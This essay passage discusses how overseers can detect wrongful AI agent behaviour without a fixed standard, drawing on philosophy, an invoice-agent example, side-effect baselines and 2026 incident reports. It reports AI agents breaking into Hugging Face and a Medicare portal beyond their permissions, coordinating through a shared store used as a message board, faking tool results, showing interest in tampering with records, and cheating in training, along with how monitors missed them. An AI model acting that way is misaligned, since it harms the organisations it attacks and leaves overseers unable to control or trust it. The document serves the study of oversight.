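Neither the theorem nor Kripke's puzzle shows that a norm exists only once somebody defines it. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, defends the opposite view for knowledge. To sort good beliefs from bad ones, as we might sort apples, we need a method for telling them apart. But to know that the method is good, we have to check that it picks out the good beliefs, so we must already know which those are.

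Chisholm distinguishes three responses. A sceptic concludes that we can't begin. A *methodist* starts with a general criterion, such as that all knowledge comes from the senses, and accepts whatever follows. A *particularist* starts with cases she is sure of, such as that she has a hand, and works out criteria from them. Chisholm is a particularist. He finds the methodist's criterion arbitrary, and thinks the senses criterion rejects good beliefs along with bad ones, because strictly applied it leaves us unsure whether there are any trees or houses. He cites Thomas Reid's traveller, who follows a fair road in the wrong direction and needs little judgement to see his mistake when the road ends in a coal pit.

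The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* notes that the same circle arises for morality, where knowing which actions are right seems to require knowing what makes them right, and the reverse. If particularists are correct that we can judge cases before we have a criterion, an accountant could know that splitting an invoice to avoid a signature is wrong before she could state a rule against it. She could then detect that a payment is wrong and not merely unusual. Software that finds unusual payments would help her by bringing her the right cases to judge.

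Chisholm concedes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". Robert Amico has objected that Chisholm gives no independent reason to prefer particularism to its rivals. Chisholm answers that it at least allows us to make progress. For an overseer, a more pressing weakness is that two judges can be sure of conflicting verdicts. Hardly anyone doubts that they have a hand, but the finance director and the head of purchasing may be certain of opposite views on whether to pay small suppliers early. Chisholm would say that if one state of mind really is preferable to another, anyone who prefers the worse one is mistaken, but he offers no way to show which judge is mistaken.

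*Reflective equilibrium* is a partial remedy. A judge starts with her verdicts on particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, so any verdict can change. Two accountants who did this together might find that one had overlooked a clause in a contract, but they might also end up with different sets of principles, each internally consistent.

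### The flying wedge

In American football, people seem to have recognised a violation before they had a rule against it. Players invented the "flying wedge", in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. Badea and Artus (2021) point out in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* that no rule forbade it. The play was dangerous, hard to stop and dull to watch, and it turned a game of skill into one of brute strength. The sport banned it, although its rules never mentioned skill or artistry.

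Badea and Artus use the example to argue that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. A rule like "always interpret the other rules artistically" would need interpreting too. Players therefore rely on values outside the rules, and may not know what those values are until something threatens them. If an overseer had asked the players beforehand to list everything they cared about, they probably would not have mentioned a ban on using people as battering rams.

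The wedge may not have broken a norm. Perhaps people had no settled view about brute strength, disliked what they saw, and created a norm by banning it. The difference matters when deciding whether to blame the team, which had followed every existing rule, but it matters less when deciding what to do about the next game. If the invoice agent finds a legal but ugly way to delay payments, the company can stop it without settling whether the company has discovered a value it already held or adopted a new one.

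The evidence for an existing norm is strongest when people who haven't consulted one another object for the same reasons. A standard they already shared would explain their agreement, even if none of them had put it into words. If people's views of a new tactic depend on whether they gain from it, the claim that it broke an unwritten norm is much weaker.

### Better and worse without an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen makes the more modest argument that people can often tell which of two arrangements is more just without knowing what perfect justice would be. We can compare two smaller mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest in the world, and knowing that the Mona Lisa is the best of all pictures wouldn't help us choose between a Picasso and a Dalí.

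Sen also accepts that reasonable people will disagree, and that their rankings may then agree only in part. Suppose three people at the company consider what the agent could do about an invoice with a small, doubtful surcharge:

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Query the surcharge | Refuse the invoice | Pay in full |
| Head of purchasing | Query the surcharge | Pay in full | Refuse the invoice |
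| Office manager, who thinks a query costs more than it saves | Pay in full | Query the surcharge | Refuse the invoice |

All three think that querying the surcharge is better than refusing the invoice, but they disagree about how paying in full compares with either option. The overseer can therefore report on behalf of all three that the agent did worse than it could have if it refuses the invoice, but not if it pays in full.

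The approach handles disagreement by giving no verdict wherever judges differ, so it will miss every disputed deviation, and adding judges leaves more cases without a verdict. It only supports comparisons between actions, and it comes close to detection only when the agent had a better option available, as it did here. Even then, an action can be worse than the best option without being wrong, since the agent could have written nearly every email a little more politely. Somebody still has to decide how far short of the best option an action must fall before it counts as a deviation.

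### Starting from the complaint

In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), the political theorist Judith Shklar begins with people's sense that somebody has wronged them, and asks when a disaster is an injustice and when it is only a misfortune. She objects to treating injustice as merely the absence of justice, a view on which a theory of justice comes first and injustice is whatever breaks its rules. An earthquake is nobody's fault, but people whose houses fell down may still blame the builders who ignored safety codes and the officials who let them. Where people draw the line between injustice and misfortune depends partly on what they think somebody could have prevented, so it moves over time.

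Suppose the invoice agent pays the largest suppliers first, and a small supplier regularly waits 90 days. No rule covers the order of payment. The agent has always done this, agents at other companies do the same, and its reasons are the usual ones, so no comparison with a reference would flag it. The small supplier's complaint could still flag it, because the complaint comes from outside the record. Shklar's approach therefore justifies detection where methods that rely on a reference are weakest.

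A complaint doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a supplier whose fraud the agent has blocked may also complain. Shklar wants people to hear the victims first, without assuming that they are always right. She expects disagreement about where misfortune ends and injustice begins, so it does not defeat her approach. Because of that disagreement, a complaint can only start an inquiry, and someone other than the complainant has to decide the outcome.

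Some people have no way to complain, or don't know that they have reason to. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of software that predicts crime from biased arrest records. The communities it affects most are the least able to get it corrected. A detector that relied on complaints would have a similar bias, because it would be best at detecting harms to people who know how and where to complain. LaCroix also argues that asking whether an AI system is aligned makes sense only once somebody has said for whom, and by what standard.

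### Departures that are improvements

Amazon's tool for rating job applicants learned from the company's past hiring to mark women down. Suppose a tool like it gives equally qualified men and women average scores of 70 and 60, and that its developer is considering two updates:

| Version | Average for men | Average for equally qualified women | Squared change in women's average |
|---|---|---|---|
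| Current | 70 | 60 | |
| Update A | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Update B | 70 | 50 | 100 |

Update A removes the prejudice and update B doubles it, but both differ from the current version by the same amount. If other companies' tools learned the same prejudice from similar records, both updates will also differ equally from those tools. A detector that looks for unusual reasons should flag both, since each changes how the model treats the applicants.

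A detector could easily report that women's scores had risen in one case and fallen in the other. But only someone who thinks the gap was unfair would consider a rise an improvement. The company's old hiring managers might have taken it to mean that the tool had stopped working, and the record would have supported them. Similarly, if LaCroix's crime software stopped sending extra patrols to a neighbourhood that the police had long searched more than others, its predictions would match past arrests less well.

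A consistency check would favour update A if the tool stated that an applicant's sex is irrelevant and then marked women down. But prejudices that a whole society shares are often consistent, since people build their other beliefs to fit them. In a country that accepted slavery, an abolitionist and someone who wanted to extend slavery could both have held consistent views, and both would have stood out from their neighbours.

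Armstrong and Mindermann examine a similar ambiguity in people. Suppose an AI system influences somebody, perhaps through manipulative advertising, and their behaviour changes. The person may be rational throughout and want different things after the change, or the influence may have overridden wants that never changed. Both explanations fit everything the person does before and after. Update A can also be explained in two ways. It corrected a mistake if the tool was always meant to find good candidates, but it broke the tool if the tool was meant to reproduce the company's hiring.

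The alarm is still useful if it leads somebody to check which applicants gained and whether they should have. It could do harm if nobody checks. A company that automatically reversed every large change in its systems would reject update A as well as update B, and so keep the prejudice.

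## Who decides that a flagged difference is wrong

After a detector flags an act, people have to find out what happened and decide whether it was wrong. They rely on a norm at every step, and different people may hold the norms for different steps.

### From a flag to a verdict

Suppose a detector ranks the invoice agent's two $9,000 payments third on Tuesday's list of flags, and the analyst on duty has time to examine five. Choosing which flags to examine is called *triage*, and the norm she applies is how much possible harm justifies an hour's work. Her manager settled part of this earlier by deciding how many hours she has. Her hours matter because most flags are false alarms when bad acts are rare.

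The reviewer reads the log and finds one invoice, one delivery note and a comment from the agent that it split the payment "to help cash flow". She has to decide whether the comment is evidence of why the agent split the payment or just the sort of text that usually accompanies one.

Next she asks what the agent was supposed to do. The written rule requires a signature on any payment above $10,000, and neither payment is that large. The finance director, who introduced the rule, says he meant it to cover any purchase above that amount, however the company pays for it. The head of purchasing says suppliers often ask for instalments and nobody has ever objected. Somebody with authority over both managers has to decide what the agent should have done.

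| Step | Norm | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | How much possible harm justifies an investigation | The analyst, within limits her manager set |
| Reading the record | What counts as evidence of the agent's reason | The analyst |
| Asking what the agent was supposed to do | The purpose of the signature rule | The finance director and the head of purchasing, who disagree |
| Deciding | Which purpose prevails, and how certain the company must be | The chief executive |
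| Changing the detector or the rules | Which future cases count as the same | Whoever maintains them |

If the chief executive accepts the split, the analyst can add it to the trusted data so that similar payments stop raising alarms. The next split may then go unnoticed, even if it is meant to avoid a signature. If he rejects it, the company can write a rule that payments to one supplier within seven days count as a single payment. That rule would also catch two legitimate $6,000 invoices in the same week, and the agent could satisfy it by waiting eight days, so a detector is still useful for whatever the rule misses.

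### When doing nothing is the reference

It might seem possible to avoid some of these judgements by choosing a neutral reference, such as the world as it would have been without the agent. Researchers have tried this in work on *side effects*, the changes an agent causes that nobody asked for. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared several such references, which they call baselines, in a 2019 paper on penalising side effects. The agent's score for reaching a state s is

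score = reward − β · d(s, s′)

where s′ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline can be

- the *starting state*, before the agent did anything;
- *inaction*, the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted;
- *stepwise inaction*, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing in its latest step only.

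In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so under the inaction baseline an unbroken vase counts as a side effect. Once the agent has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

The same thing could happen with a disputed bill. Suppose the bank will pay $5,000 at noon unless somebody cancels the order. The company tells the invoice agent to cancel it, and the agent does so at 11:00. The first row of the table shows how the agent's next step is judged under each baseline, and the other rows show two more cases.

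| What happens next | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | The company's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent restores the order at 11:30 and the bank pays | Different | Same | Different | Wrong |
| A colleague buys stationery while the agent does nothing | Different | Same | Same | Fine |
| The agent, having unlocked an account to make a payment, leaves it unlocked | Different | Different | Same | Wrong |

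Each baseline differs from the company's judgment in one case. The starting-state baseline holds the agent responsible for every change, so an agent penalised this way might try to stop the colleague from buying stationery. The stepwise inaction baseline would have flagged the unlocking when it happened, but it gives the agent no reason to lock the account again, because the account would stay unlocked if the agent did nothing now.

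"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If it means that bills go unpaid, every payment the agent makes is a side effect. If it means that the bookkeepers take over, the baseline is whatever they would have done, including paying the surcharge. Whoever picks the baseline therefore decides which changes the agent is responsible for, and that is a large part of what the company wanted to learn from the detector.

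### Three alerts before the connection

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to have no access to the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three alerts from its own monitoring:

| Date | Signal | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
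| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network | Agents in a hacking test were using a shared software store as a message board and as a route to other systems | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the store stopped working | Somebody had gained administrator control of the store | Took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
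| 19 July | Unusual account activity linked to the store | Agents in the same kind of test were behind it | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |

The intrusion at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the first alert. Hugging Face noticed it independently and cut off the agents' access by 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after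 the attack.

Written rules would have settled whether the agents were doing wrong. They had no permission to use the internet, and their instructions told them to solve each task through one specified weakness. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. But none of the three alerts was a response to an agent breaking these rules. The first came from a pattern that security staff already associate with intruders, the second followed a breakdown, and the third came from activity that looked unusual.

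The first alert was also correct. The responders identified the test and the message board on 27 June, so the failure came in deciding what the facts meant. Scanning a network is ordinary behaviour for an agent in a hacking test, so it probably looked less serious than it was. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Apparently, the people who had seen the anomaly did not have the authority to call it a deviation.

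### Departures that raised no alarm

In two other cases that became public in 2026, the developers learned of a departure only by searching old records.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending obtained non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

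| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a weakness | 88 |

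OpenAI's Jason Kwon later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had waited because it wanted to establish more of the facts, and that it now thinks it is better to tell people early with partial information. A company can tell the people affected about a possible wrong before anyone has decided whether it was one, which matters when the standard in question is theirs. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says its models accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". It was up to the Australian government to authorise that access, and the government is now considering whether the access also broke the law.

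Anthropic began its own search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the access.

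In both reviews, the companies searched for something fairly definite. Anthropic looked for internet access from environments that should have been sealed, and OpenAI looked for behaviour like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A few odd signals in one incident had given both companies a description they could check their records against. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. This is good evidence for using anomaly detection to discover new kinds of fault and written criteria to find further cases. It also suggests that the detectors running earlier in the year missed a great deal.

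Anthropic's verdict was harder to reach than OpenAI's. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. The instructions set no limits on where it could look. A configuration mistake had given it internet access, so real companies looked like part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and a third stopped.

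Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. But it judges that the second model, whatever it believed, fell short of ideal behaviour by going to such lengths to publish a malicious software package. No instruction had set a limit on how much effort was acceptable. Anthropic made this judgement about its own product afterwards, by examining the case, and was also in talks with METR about an outside review. OpenAI calls its agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Its written instructions made that verdict much easier to reach.

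### What developers' monitors look for

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Its monitors check both this reasoning and the agents' actions for signs of deception, cheating, reward hacking, removal of data, evasion of security controls, sabotage and destructive behaviour. OpenAI named these kinds of misbehaviour in advance, but terms as broad as "deception" leave the monitoring model a lot to interpret. Other parts of its plan are less specific. New sensors are meant to detect anomalies in running workloads, and audits to find failures that existing tests do not cover.

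Anthropic plans to expand its monitoring of test transcripts for "unexpected behavior". This comes closer to detection without a stated standard, but Anthropic doesn't explain how a monitor will decide what to expect. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, covers detection both with and without a stated standard. It recommends alerts for "anomalous or unauthorised behaviour" and a way to interrupt an agent.

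OpenAI now also expects the teams it notifies of a serious flag to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The new default seems right for overseers who lack a full standard, because they can pause the activity before deciding whether it is wrong. But it still depends on what the responders mean by "false positive". The alert of 27 June correctly reported that agents were scanning the network, but a responder who thought such scanning normal in a hacking test could still have called it a false positive within minutes.

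OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify who may pause a test and who may approve restarting it. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI built and tuned them knowing what had happened, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's safeguards.

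Monitoring during training also requires a standard for what counts as cheating. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage, usually by looking up answers on public websites or in a project's history. It adds that people sometimes want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, so the boundary between cheating and a useful shortcut is hard to draw.

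### How far reviewers agree

Most measurements of agreement between human reviewers come from simpler judgements than these. When OpenAI's Long Ouyang and colleagues trained an early assistant in 2022, the raters they hired to compare its answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a similar project at Anthropic that year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that the company's researchers agreed with its hired raters on about 63% of comparisons. Chance would produce 50% agreement, so 63% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Both groups were choosing the better of two replies, which is partly a matter of taste. Reviewers may agree more often than this about a break-in, and less often about whether an agent tried too hard.

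The number of bad cases reviewers find also depends on how they define a bad case. METR had a language model search the agents' transcripts for interest in tampering with their own records. Using a narrow definition, it found such interest in at least 20% of the agents. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria and included some attempts to tamper with the scoring.

METR needed a language model because the record was too large for three people to read in their six days on OpenAI's premises. It contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The AI analysts had much worse judgement than human researchers and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project under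 a harmless-sounding label. One analyst described this without making clear that it was malicious. A second analyst, asked to review the case, thought the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change. The judge that Zhong and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when it described retrieving an official fix as routine.

The record can also be false. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. It saw no sign of larger deceptions but could not rule them out. An overseer who judges an agent by its log may therefore need a second record that the agent cannot alter.

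### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work a legal duty. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or rates people's creditworthiness, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so as to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
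- remain aware that people tend to trust automated output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The Act does not define an anomaly or say what performance an overseer should expect. Other articles fill part of the gap by requiring the provider to state the system's intended purpose and expected accuracy in the instructions for use, and the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer would therefore judge what is "unexpected" first against the provider's own description. If the provider promised only that the system would match past hiring, as it might for a tool like Amazon's, the Act's separate requirements on bias would have to cover any prejudice carried over from that hiring.

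When a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or another bodily feature, the Act also requires two competent people to each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work. Checking a match is easier than reaching most verdicts about an AI agent, because the match is either right or wrong.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even if Article 14 had been in force, it probably would not have applied to the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Act generally exempts research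 and testing before a system goes on the market. It probably would not cover the invoice agent either, because paying a company's suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses.
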